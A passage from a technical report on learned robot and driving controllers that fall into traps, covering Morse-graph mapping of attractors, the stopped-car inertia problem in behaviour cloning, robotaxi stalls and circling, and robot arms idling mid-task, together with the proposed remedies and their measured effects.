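| Lyapunov Neural Network | 97.54% | 30.18% | 667.1 million | 341.9 million |
| Morse graph | 97.49% | 98.5% | 6.6 million | 6.6 million |

The first two methods need a formula for the controller, so they can't be used on the neural network controller. The Lyapunov Neural Network did as well as the Morse graph on LQR, but needed about 100 times as many steps. On the learned policy, it missed more than two thirds of the basin.

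For finding traps, coverage of the state space outside the goal's basin matters more. The other three methods search only for that basin. With the learned policy, the Morse graph left 1.25% of the state space unexplained, while the Lyapunov Neural Network left 81.44%, almost exactly the share from which the policy fails.

The Morse graph reduced computation less for a simulated car with a learned controller, using 520 million steps against 704.6 million. For one controller of the acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint, it used more steps, 2.1 billion against 533 million. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) gives a much lower figure for the pendulum's map, 120,000 steps. The earlier figure fits the grid better, since about 66,000 corners at 100 steps each make 6.6 million.

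### Coarse grids and false loops

Extra arrows can make a long detour look like a cycle. The simulated car can't reverse, so when it reaches the goal facing the wrong way, its learned controller drives a loop to correct the heading. On a coarse grid, Vieira and colleagues found a large ring-shaped attractor, which suggested that the car might circle forever. A finer grid distinguished the detour from a real cycle and left a smaller attractor that contained the goal. In the reference test, the controller succeeded from all one million starting states.

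With an LQR controller for the same car, even a map with 1,048,576 cells identified none of the goal's basin. It showed a single attractor covering 74% of the space, which is uninformative but not false. The other methods wrongly assigned some failing states to the goal's basin because they assumed that the goal was an attractor. Some runs that started near the goal left the mapped area, so it wasn't one.

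If the runs are very short, hardly any state leaves its cell or the cells next to it, and the whole space can merge into one attractor. Longer runs avoid this but take more computation.

A good map can also guide a repair without retraining. A hand-designed steering rule brought the car to its goal from 70.65% of starting states, which make up the goal's basin. Vieira and colleagues picked a second target inside that basin and aimed a copy of the rule at it. A map of the copy's behavior showed that it could bring the car into the basin from all the remaining states. Using the copy first and then switching to the original rule brought the car to its goal from every starting state.

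The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. The acrobot has four, and dividing each axis into 32 gives its 1,048,576 cells. At the same resolution, six dimensions need about 1.07 billion cells, and a humanoid robot with 67 dimensions would need about 7 × 10¹⁰⁰. Even with two cells per axis, the humanoid would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, reduce the number of cells by using a neural network to define them. They follow each run until it settles, label its starting state with the attractor it reached, and train the network to predict the label. The dividing lines inside the trained network then form the grid. In a five-dimensional example with two attractors, this took about 2,852 cells, compared with 161,051 for a uniform grid. The number still grows exponentially, roughly as 5ⁿ instead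 of 11ⁿ for n dimensions. Only 4% of the trained networks gave a correct map in five dimensions, but training took little enough compute to repeat until a network had a low error.

But a low error doesn't guarantee that the map is complete. In another of their examples, fewer than 4% of the starting states led to one of the attractors, so a network could miss that attractor and still have a low error. A rare trap is easy to miss for the same reason.

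### Mapping a humanoid in two dimensions

MORALS avoids the large grid by compressing the state first. One neural network, the encoder, turns the robot's state into two numbers between −1 and 1, called the latent state. A second network reconstructs the full state from them, and a third predicts the next latent state. All three train together on recorded runs. The method then builds a Morse graph from the third network's predictions, using a grid over the two latent dimensions.

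The resulting graph often has more nodes than necessary. Vieira and colleagues sort the nodes into three groups: attractors that contain the final states of successful runs, nodes from which a run may still reach one of those attractors, and all other nodes. For a humanoid that has to stand up, the graph had twelve nodes, with one in the first group, four in the second and seven in the third.

The maps were tested on runs not used to train the networks. Precision is the share of starting states placed in the desired basin that succeed, and recall is the share of successful starting states placed in that basin.

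| System | Dimensions | Success rate of the controller | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |

Predicting success everywhere would also score well on the systems in the last two rows, so those results are less impressive than they look. With three latent dimensions instead of two, MORALS predicted success for every humanoid run and reached 89% precision and 100% recall, so about 890 of every 1,000 test runs succeeded. The two-dimensional map places about 810 of those successes in the desired basin, along with about 80 of the 110 failures, so it screens out only about 30 failures. The pendulum and the cart are better evidence, since most of their runs fail and the maps still pick out the successes.

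Precision was 65% and recall was 100% on a harder task for the hand, lifting the cube and carrying it to a target. Predicting success from every state would again give about the same result, because the controllers for the harder tasks succeeded from 50–65% of states.

Because of the compression, MORALS also loses the original method's guarantee. Its graph describes the learned model, which may differ from the robot, and two quite different robot states may be compressed to the same two numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate isn't conservative. Enlarging the Lipschitz bound doesn't restore the guarantee, because the error is in the model. When they doubled the bound for the humanoid, precision rose by only one point and recall fell from 91% to 56%. They also restarted every trial in which the method found fewer than two attractors, so finding a second attractor is weak evidence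 that a trap exists.

### When a learned map can be trusted

*Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that would restore the guarantee. Let E be the encoder, f the real dynamics and g the learned dynamics. Suppose g sends every point of a region N of the latent space to a point inside N that is at least a distance τ from N's boundary. If the distance between g(E(x)) and E(f(x)) is less than τ for every state x that E maps into N, then the real system also stays among those states and has an attractor there.

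For example, suppose N is the interval from −1 to 1 and the model maps every point in it to a point between −0.8 and 0.8. The spare distance is 0.2. If the model's one-step error never exceeds 0.15, the real system's next latent state lies between −0.95 and 0.95, so the run can't leave N.

The condition is hard to verify because it must hold for every state in the region, and testing a sample of states can refute it but not prove it. Bailon and colleagues call the check intractable in practice. In several of their examples, sampled states violated the condition even though the map agreed with what was already known about the system.

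The learned model can also add attractors. In a population model with three age groups, a direct map showed two attractors, while a map of the learned two-dimensional version showed three. The learned model's errors were much larger than the grid cells, and the third attractor disappeared when the researchers doubled the width of the cells, so it may be an artefact of the learned model, although the test isn't conclusive. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper on the underlying theory, also describes learned dynamics that are more complicated than the original, and shows that merging nodes can recover the simpler structure.

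The most demanding example was an equation for how a mixture separates into two phases, simulated in 64 dimensions. The equation has two stable end states, and for each of 10,000 starting states, the map had to predict which one it would reach.

| Latent dimensions | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 0.585% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 56.9% | 0.324% | 42.75% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 0.071% | 39.82% |

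This map misclassifies very few states, but it leaves at least two fifths of all states undecided. That balance is useful for a safety test because a developer can examine the undecided states separately. However, the system isn't a robot, and its two end states are known in advance.

### Working from noisy or scarce data

A physical robot can't start from every corner of a grid, so *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian process to a limited number of short runs, which may be noisy. This statistical model predicts where a run will land and how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty replaces the Lipschitz bound in deciding how far to enlarge the landing area, and new runs can target the regions where it is greatest.

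The confidence level applies to the centre of each cell separately, not to the whole map. At a level of 95%, a grid of 65,536 cells could have about 3,300 centres whose true landing point lies outside the predicted range. One missing arrow can make a node with an exit look like an attractor.

A Gaussian process also assumes smooth motion. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (Rivas, Kalies and colleagues, 2025) instead fits several simple laws of motion and the boundaries at which the system switches between them. The paper tests this method on two two-dimensional systems, using 50 recorded runs of each. The first, a pair of genes that suppress each other, changes its motion abruptly at certain thresholds. The correct map has 9 nodes, and the hybrid method found 9, while the Gaussian process found 19. The second system has a limit cycle around an unstable resting point, and its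 correct map has 4 nodes. The hybrid method found all 4, but using a single Lipschitz bound for the whole space merged everything into one node because the bound was so large.

A robot's motion also changes abruptly when a foot or finger touches something, so this approach could be useful for real robots, but the published tests go no higher than two dimensions. A developer who needs the goal's basin rather than a full map can use the method in *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues, 2026), which certifies the basin from sparse data if a Lipschitz bound is known.

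### Which cycles are wanted

Even a perfect map doesn't show which attractors are spurious, because that depends on where the goal is. In the six-cell example, if the goal is in F, the E–F cycle is a success and C is a trap. If the goal is in C, the cycle is a trap and C is a success, even though the arrows are the same.

A designer also cannot treat every cycle as a fault. Li and colleagues' agents with memory, from the previous section, reached their goal in a maze on every lap of a limit cycle. This happened with three types of network and two training methods.

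The environment's reset after each success doesn't explain these cycles by itself. Li and colleagues started a network from 100,000 random memory states and fed it repeating sequences of observations. Its memory often fell into a loop, but only some loops produced the actions that would have led to those observations in the real maze. Those that did also matched the agent's behaviour closely, with similar routes producing similar loops.

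The loops encode the agent's skill. In one experiment, the researchers started an agent with the memory state from a successful cycle, keeping only the components most closely related to its route and randomising the rest. The agent typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only those components and kept the others, the advantage disappeared. A repair that broke up every cycle would therefore destroy the skill along with any traps. The study covers only tasks that restart after each success. Li and colleagues expect that good policies for continuous tasks may settle at fixed points or behave chaotically instead.

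So the designer has to label the attractors, and the map makes part of this easy. If the arrows are complete and a node with no way out contains no goal cell, every run that enters it fails. If the node contains a goal cell, the designer has to check further, because a run could circle through the neighbouring cells without reaching the goal.

MORALS takes its labels from how recorded runs end, so time limits are a problem here too. A harder version of the humanoid task lowered the robot's maximum speed, and some runs counted as failures only because the robot had not steadied itself before time ran out. Precision fell from 91% to 78%, partly because the map placed these slow runs in the basin of success.

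## The driverless car that would not restart

Most of the policies described so far learned from a reward. A policy can also learn by copying recorded demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Each training example pairs what a driver saw with what the driver did, and training adjusts a neural network until its output matches the driver's. A policy trained this way has no reward to exploit, but it can still get stuck.

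*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in which simulated cars trained by behavior cloning would stop, for example at a red light, and then fail to move off again. In the training data, a car that is standing still is nearly always still in the next frame too. The network therefore learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it doesn't accelerate once the car has stopped.

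### How standing still becomes a habit

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 300 video frames and presses the throttle in the last one. A policy that receives only the car's speed gets the same input in every frame, because the speed is always zero. If it presses the throttle as often as the driver did, the car restarts with probability 1/300 per frame. At ten frames a second, the car waits 30 seconds on average, whatever colour the light is. If the policy always takes the most likely action, the car never restarts, even though the policy's action matches the driver's in 299 of the 300 frames, an accuracy of 99.7%.

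Codevilla and colleagues' network outputs an amount of throttle rather than a probability, but the effect is much the same. They trained it to minimise the absolute error, so its best output is the median throttle across frames that look alike to it. If the driver used no throttle in more than half of those frames, the median is zero. A stopped car then gets no throttle and stays stopped, which makes this a fixed point. Pressing the throttle would free the car, so this is a trap rather than a dead end.

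A camera helps less than one might expect. Suppose the light turns green in the last of the 300 frames and the driver leaves at once. Suppose also that the network always recognises a green light but mistakes red for green 1% of the time. About three of the 299 red frames then look green, so the driver accelerated in only one of the four frames that look green. Staying put is still the most likely action, even at a real green light. Going becomes more likely than staying only if the network mistakes red for green in fewer than one in 299 red frames.

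The example is harsh because the driver reacts so quickly that there is only one frame of a car standing at a green light. A stalled car can face that same view for minutes.

### What the driving tests showed

Codevilla and colleagues worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right". It learned from ten hours of driving in one town, done by a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes each for empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. The car succeeds if it reaches its destination within a time limit and without a collision. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

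The share of such failures rose as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. More recordings of ordinary driving don't change the ratio of waiting to starting, so they don't correct the network's tendency to stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues explain that the variety of the data grows too slowly compared with its most common behaviour. In most settings, they got their best results with only ten hours of data.

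Removing the speed from the input would break the most direct link, but the network needs it to determine when to accelerate or brake. The researchers kept it and also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the image-processing part to pick up cues such as clear road and traffic lights, so the network relies less on the speed reading. The table shows the share of routes completed without and with this added task.

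| Streets | Familiar town and weather, without | Familiar, with | New town and weather, without | New, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular traffic | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense traffic | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

The success rate rose most, by 24 points, on the empty streets of the new town, but by only 2 points in regular traffic there. Success rates don't measure stalling alone, so some of the gain may have come from better driving in general. When the researchers retrained the full network with different random seeds, its success rate varied by about 4% on empty streets but by 38% in dense traffic. The gain of 11 points in dense traffic could therefore be due to chance, while the gain on empty streets probably isn't. Some cars still stalled with the speed prediction.

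### Stalls, crashes and misread lights

Two of the retrained networks differed only in their random seed, yet one crashed more often and the other ran out of time more often because it tended to stop for no good reason. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, describe this as a trade-off, since a car that uses more throttle stalls less but is more likely to hit other cars. They therefore judge a policy by the sum of its stall and collision rates. They count a car as stalled after 15 seconds at almost zero speed.

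Samsami and colleagues' method compresses the view of the scene into 128 variables and keeps only those whose past values improve the prediction of the car's next speed, which left two. They report that the method reduced stalls by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods, so fixing one failure doesn't have to worsen the other.

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues split the decision into two stages. The first predicts whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and the second uses that prediction to set the steering, throttle and brake. Training thus includes the reason the driver stopped. In the town and weather used for training, the share of NoCrash routes that ended in a stall fell sharply.

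| Streets | Stalls, one stage | Stalls, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 17% | 1% |
| Regular traffic | 9% | 1% |
| Dense traffic | 16% | 6% |

The paper also lists a stall rate of 40% for the one-stage network on empty streets in new weather. That can't be a share of all routes, because the network completed 72% of them. A separate breakdown of failures lists the routes that ran out of time at 20%, which is more plausible.

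In the same weather, only 10% of routes ran out of time in regular traffic and 11% in dense traffic. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that moving traffic can free a stalled car by changing its view. This is plausible, since a fixed point requires an unchanging view. But collisions ended 8% of routes on empty streets, 34% in regular traffic and 57% in dense traffic, so fewer cars in traffic also stayed on the road long enough to stall.

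Hiding the car's speed and previous controls from the network was not a good alternative. When the researchers replaced these values with random numbers, the success rate in regular traffic fell from 90% to 50%.

Some of the remaining stalls had a different cause. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 routes on which cars had stalled at traffic lights. They took the part of each image that most influenced the network and found the training images that the network represented most similarly. When a car was stuck at a green light, the similar images showed a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. About three quarters of these cars were apparently staying still for something that wasn't there. The trap works the same way, because a stationary car keeps the same view and repeats its mistake, but fixing it requires better vision rather than a weaker link between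 speed and throttle.

### Wrong cause or unfamiliar situation

Researchers disagree about why policies learn such habits. Codevilla and colleagues blame causal confusion, an idea from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Suppose a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from that light, even though braking causes the light to come on. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to predict braking from the pedestrians in view, and it drives better.

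De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in five simple tasks, including the video game *Pong*, where they printed it on the screen as a number. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In *Pong*, the policies that received it predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately but played worse. In an earlier driving experiment that the paper cites, a policy that received the car's past positions also predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

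A policy can learn to copy the last action for the same reason it can learn to stand still. If a driver does the same thing in 299 of 300 consecutive frames, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right 99.7% of the time on recordings. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action instead of the driver's.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose experiments to find out which inputs matter. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then run it with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree. Samsami and colleagues object that the work required grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the method impractical for driving.

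In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues accept that policies rely too heavily on past actions but reject the causal explanation. A confounder, in their sense, is a common cause that distorts the apparent link between what the driver sees and does. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe every relevant variable, so nothing was confounded. They blame covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts. If a car brakes by mistake at a yellow light, "brake" becomes part of its next input, so it brakes again and soon reaches situations the human driver never showed it.

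The harm from such a mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a policy makes a new mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. If it recovers at once, it makes about Tε mistakes in total. If one mistake leads to a mistake at every later step, the total can grow with T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10.

The usual remedy is DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels the right action for situations the learner actually reaches. In the traffic-light example, the expert would label the stalled car's frames "go". A hundred such frames would easily outweigh the three red ones that look green. Spencer and colleagues propose a method, ALICE, that needs no further help from the expert. It uses a simulator to estimate how often the learner reaches each situation and gives matching demonstrations more weight. Counting the single green-light frame a hundred times would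 have the same effect as adding a hundred new labels. But this works only if the expert visited the situation at least occasionally.

Spencer and colleagues prove error bounds for ALICE but don't show it freeing a stalled car. They found nothing to repair on the standard benchmarks, because plain behaviour cloning already came close to the expert on most of them. For example, it scored 3,258 on a simulated hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had reported weak results, and got reasonable performance by using stronger training and different networks.

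The two explanations differ most clearly on what unlimited data would do. According to Spencer and colleagues, cloning would eventually reproduce the expert if the learner could observe everything relevant and the demonstrations covered every situation. The rise in stalls with more data does not necessarily contradict this, because Codevilla and colleagues' extra recordings came from the same expert in the same town and probably contained very few cars left standing at green lights.

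Spencer and colleagues also concede that a hidden cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. Codevilla and colleagues' experiment may be such a case, because the demonstrating program received the position of everything around the car, while the network received only a single camera image. When the image doesn't show why the car stopped, the car's speed may be the best remaining clue.

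In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe both explanations and conclude that these failures, under either name, remain "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Each instance has needed its own repair, and no repair has been shown to work on another instance.

In their own example, a large robot policy stays fixed while a small network learns corrections from a human operator. Each correction is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the small network raised the success rate from 57.5% to 95%, but the rate fell to 40% when the network also received the large policy's action as input. In many of the failed runs, the gripper hovered over the target and made small back-and-forth movements until time ran out.

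Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. They prove that, with the extra input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from the same inputs. That equivalence alone doesn't make the task impossible, but a small network with only a few corrections can't learn that much. This explanation is close to Spencer and colleagues'.

### Robotaxis that circled or stopped

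The stall rates from CARLA come from small networks, none newer than 2023, so they are a poor guide to current end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Figures from public roads are scarce. California's utilities regulator counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a driverless car can't proceed without outside help, but the robotaxi company Waymo claims confidentiality for its data on these stops in its quarterly reports.

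On December 9, 2024, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, kept circling a parking lot with a passenger, Mike Johns, on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (January 2025). Johns counted eight circles, according to Bacon's *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. Waymo noticed the problem and called him through the car's system. The employee, who couldn't steer the car remotely, asked him to use the app and then tried to get the car to pull over.

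Accounts differ on how the car got free. Waymo told FOX Business that its support team stopped the circling and the car then drove Johns to his destination, just over five minutes late (*Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*). In KTRK-TV's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns says he worked out a fix himself. Both accounts may be partly right, since the employee had asked for his help.

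The employee mentioned a possible "routing issue", and Waymo later said that a software update had fixed the problem. The company gave no further detail about the cause in these reports. The circling looks like a limit cycle, but it isn't known whether a learned policy produced it or whether the car would eventually have left the lot by itself.

Repeated visits to one place don't always mean that a car is stuck. In May 2026, Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) quoted a resident who had counted 50 cars in an hour. The count doesn't show that any car was looping, because many cars passing through once would produce the same traffic as a few cars circling. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, Waymo said that its cars wait in certain areas to respond quickly to demand. It told WSB-TV (2026) that it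 had "already addressed this routing behavior".

The largest documented case is a mass stall in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. According to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

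This kind of delay can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the newest faces a wait of 15 minutes. The waiting cars block the road, but each is following its instructions and its wait ends when the answer comes, so in the terms used earlier this is a slow run and not a trap.

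Waymo says the cars resolved more than 96% of the stops by driving on autonomously, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the cars by hand in the remaining cases. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. The company says it can't always tell whether a car needed the remote help it received. Waymo's separate account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

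SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing shows roughly that many stops, made by at most 829 cars. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. Two cars that are each waiting for the other can stay stuck even after both have permission to go.

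Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. In the example above, cutting requests from 15 to 9 a minute would let the staff clear the backlog. The size of the surge the real system can handle depends on the number of remote operators per car, which Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March 2026.

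## The robot arm that stops halfway

Robot arms that learn from demonstrations can stall much as the driverless cars did, often in the middle of a task. For example, an arm may reach for a glass, stop just short of it and stay there with its motors on. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) call this idling in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*. They detect it from the joints alone, counting the robot as idling if the distance its joints move between consecutive steps stays below a threshold ε for more than T steps.

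Their main test used nine simulated tasks for a pair of arms, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack. People demonstrated each task 214 to 616 times by remote control, often pausing briefly before a difficult movement. The main policy, PAC, learned from these recordings and tended to stop before the same kinds of movement. The researchers also tested a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers into a plan of movement, and a physical three-fingered hand that had to plug in a connector.

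| Policy | Task | Failures that include idling |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | simulated two-arm tasks | 84.9% |
| PAC, small movements removed from the data | simulated two-arm tasks | 3.5% |
| Diffusion policy | simulated two-arm tasks | 22.3% |
| ACT | physical connector insertion | 90% |

These shares don't show how many failures idling caused. An arm may also stop because it has already dropped the glass, and then it would have failed anyway.

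PAC's training minimises absolute error, as the driving network's did, so PAC also learns to hold still wherever the demonstrators held still in more than half of the frames that look alike to it. This can happen even without the causal confusion that some researchers blamed for the stalled cars.

An arm could also stand still because the policy switches rapidly between movements that cancel out. To test this, Chen and colleagues drew several actions from the policy in the same state and measured how much they varied. The average variance was 0.00038 in idle states and 0.0023 in other states, about six times as much. The policy was therefore repeating nearly the same ineffective action. As with a stalled car, the view stays the same while the arm is motionless, so the policy keeps repeating its action. This is a trap whenever another movement would still complete the task.

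### Pushing the arm back

Their remedy, Pause-Induced Perturbations, leaves the policy unchanged. When the detector finds that the arm is idling, it replaces the policy's command with

command = σ × current joint positions + (1 − σ) × starting joint positions

With σ = 0.6, the commanded pose is 40% of the way back to the starting pose, so a joint that started at 0° and is now at 50° gets a command to go to 30°. The policy then resumes from a slightly different position. The command pushes the arm towards the start because the training data is more likely to include positions closer to it.

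In simulation, the detector compared successive blocks of 20 steps and responded when the total change in the arms' pose stayed below 0.06 for eight steps. On the physical robot, it compared successive predicted actions and responded when they differed by less than 0.001 for two steps. The push then lifted the arm 5 cm over half a second.

A push frees a deterministic policy only if it moves the robot out of the trap's basin of attraction. The faulty robot from the section on the lunar lander halves its distance to position 4 at every step, although its goal is at 10. If it started at 0, the formula pushes it from 4 back to 2.4, and it then returns to 4. No push of this kind can free it, because every position is in the same basin. An arm that has stopped just short of a glass may be in a much smaller basin, since the demonstrations contain many successful approaches from nearby.

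The push raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points across the nine simulated tasks, with 1,000 trials per task. The gain was almost 10 points for the fruit bowl and about 7 for placing objects on a rack, but smaller for insertion tasks, where the objects often ended up in positions unlike any in the demonstrations. The paper's summary puts the gain at 5 to 10 points. On the physical connector task, the success rate rose by 15 to 35 points, depending on the connector. That is only three to seven more successes in 20 trials, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

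Most of the idle failures probably remained. If a policy fails in 40 of 100 runs and 84.9% of those failures include idling, there are about 34 idle failures, and a gain of 4.4 points would mean the push prevented roughly one in eight of them. But the push did better than adding random noise throughout the run or choosing unfamiliar actions, so its timing and direction appear to matter.

Chen and colleagues also used the rescued runs for further training. They made the actions in successful runs more likely and the actions that led to idling in failed runs less likely. After 5,000 practice runs per task, another 250 ordinary runs barely helped, but 250 runs with pushes still did. Training against the actions that led to idling added about 3 points over training on successes alone.

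An arm can also stall because its motors can't carry out very small commands. *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes an "execution deadlock" in which successive commands hardly change and are too weak to overcome static friction. Suppose a joint needs a command of at least 1° to start moving and the policy outputs 0.5°. The joint stays where it is, so the policy outputs 0.5° again. Li and colleagues compare successive plans and add random noise when the difference falls below 0.01. On a low-cost physical arm, this cut the average length of a run by 59%. The result supports disturbing the robot only when it has stalled, though it doesn't show how many of the stalls would have been permanent.

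A movement threshold misses an arm that keeps moving without making progress. The diffusion policy in the two-arm tasks, for example, could repeat the same failed attempt, so the researchers raised the threshold and required 200 steps of little change. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate monitors for erratic movements and for lack of progress. The second monitor is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The paper suggests consulting it less often because progress takes longer to become visible.

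### Pauses that keep an arm from starting

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) is the clearest test of whether pauses in the demonstrations cause stalls. A low-cost arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, with two red balls nearby as distractors. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on recordings of a person doing this by remote control. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on data from other robots. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

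The recordings began a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. After the first Diffusion Policy models failed to start, Cowling cut these still openings, which made up 17.4% of all frames, and trained new models on the rest.

| Policy | Demonstrations | Runs in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | original | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy | idle opening removed | 15 of 150 |
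| SmolVLA | original | 94 of 200 |
| ACT | original | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5 | original | 0 of 310 |

Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150. Nine of the 15 remaining failures to start came from models trained on only 12 demonstrations. The commands stayed close to the starting pose, so the arm was following the policy and had not jammed.

Cowling tested the two versions on different days, and they didn't always share random seeds. To rule out a change in the equipment, Cowling retrained a model on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new ones. It failed to start in 9 of 10 runs. But two others retrained on the same recordings, with a different averaging setting, failed to start in only 8 of 20. Five of the original models also started more often in bright light (16 of 50 runs) than in dim light (2 of 50). The averaging setting and the lighting both had smaller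 effects than cutting the openings.

An arm that fails to start within 30 seconds might just be slow. Diffusion Policy spends 0.8 seconds carrying out 24 steps of each plan, so it makes about 37 plans in a run. If every plan had the same independent chance q of starting the arm, 106 failures in 110 runs would put q at about one in a thousand. The arm would then take 13 minutes to start on average, which for most purposes is the same as not starting. Some of SmolVLA's 94 failures, however, might have ended with more time. When it did start, it took a median of 3.6 seconds, but one start in ten came after 16 seconds.

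Cowling suggests that the length of a policy's plan affects whether it freezes. At 30 frames a second, a 2.8-second pause lasts 84 frames. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps at a time, so for the first 36 frames of the pause, the correct plan is to stay still throughout. ACT predicts 100 steps, so even at the first frame its plan includes the beginning of the movement. SmolVLA, which predicts 50 steps, also fits this account. But π0.5 predicts 50 steps too and never froze, and Cowling doesn't explain the difference.

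The random seed can matter too. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 runs each.

Pauses in the data are therefore not sufficient for a stall, nor are they necessary. The policy for the connector task learned from a simulated expert whose recordings contained no pauses, yet 90% of the policy's failures included idling. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the real world, and to camera images that don't let the policy tell neighbouring states apart. Cutting pauses could not have helped this policy, but the push did.

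### Which pauses to cut

Idle time at the start of a demonstration is easy to cut and contains little of value. Pauses in the middle of a task are harder to deal with, because people often slow down when the next movement requires precision. When Chen and colleagues removed small movements from their data and had the policy carry out 40 steps at a time without new observations, idling nearly disappeared, but the success rate often fell, even after extensive tuning. They suspect that the filter also removed examples of precise movement.

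Developers use different thresholds for what counts as a pause. *MoMaGen* (2025) removes a segment if no joint position changes by more than 0.001 over five steps. Its operators hesitated before grasping because depth was hard to judge in the simulator. According to the paper, such pauses do the most harm to policies with little memory. Like the car that received only its speed, a policy that receives only the current state can't distinguish the first moment of a pause from the last.

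*SCAP* (2026) uses a stricter definition of stillness, in which every joint moves less than 0.0001 radians (about 0.006°) and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.1 mm. It removes such steps wherever they occur and makes the next remaining position the target. The stricter definition should spare more of the slow, precise movements, but removing steps means that a 32-step plan no longer corresponds to a fixed length of time in the original recording.

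A robot also needs to learn when not to move. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained models in simulation with empty, meaningless and impossible instructions. Two of them, for example, moved even when the instruction was impossible. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six. A developer who deletes every example of waiting from the training data also deletes the evidence of when to wait, though the paper does not attribute the models' behavior to removing pauses.

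### A skill the robot has but does not use

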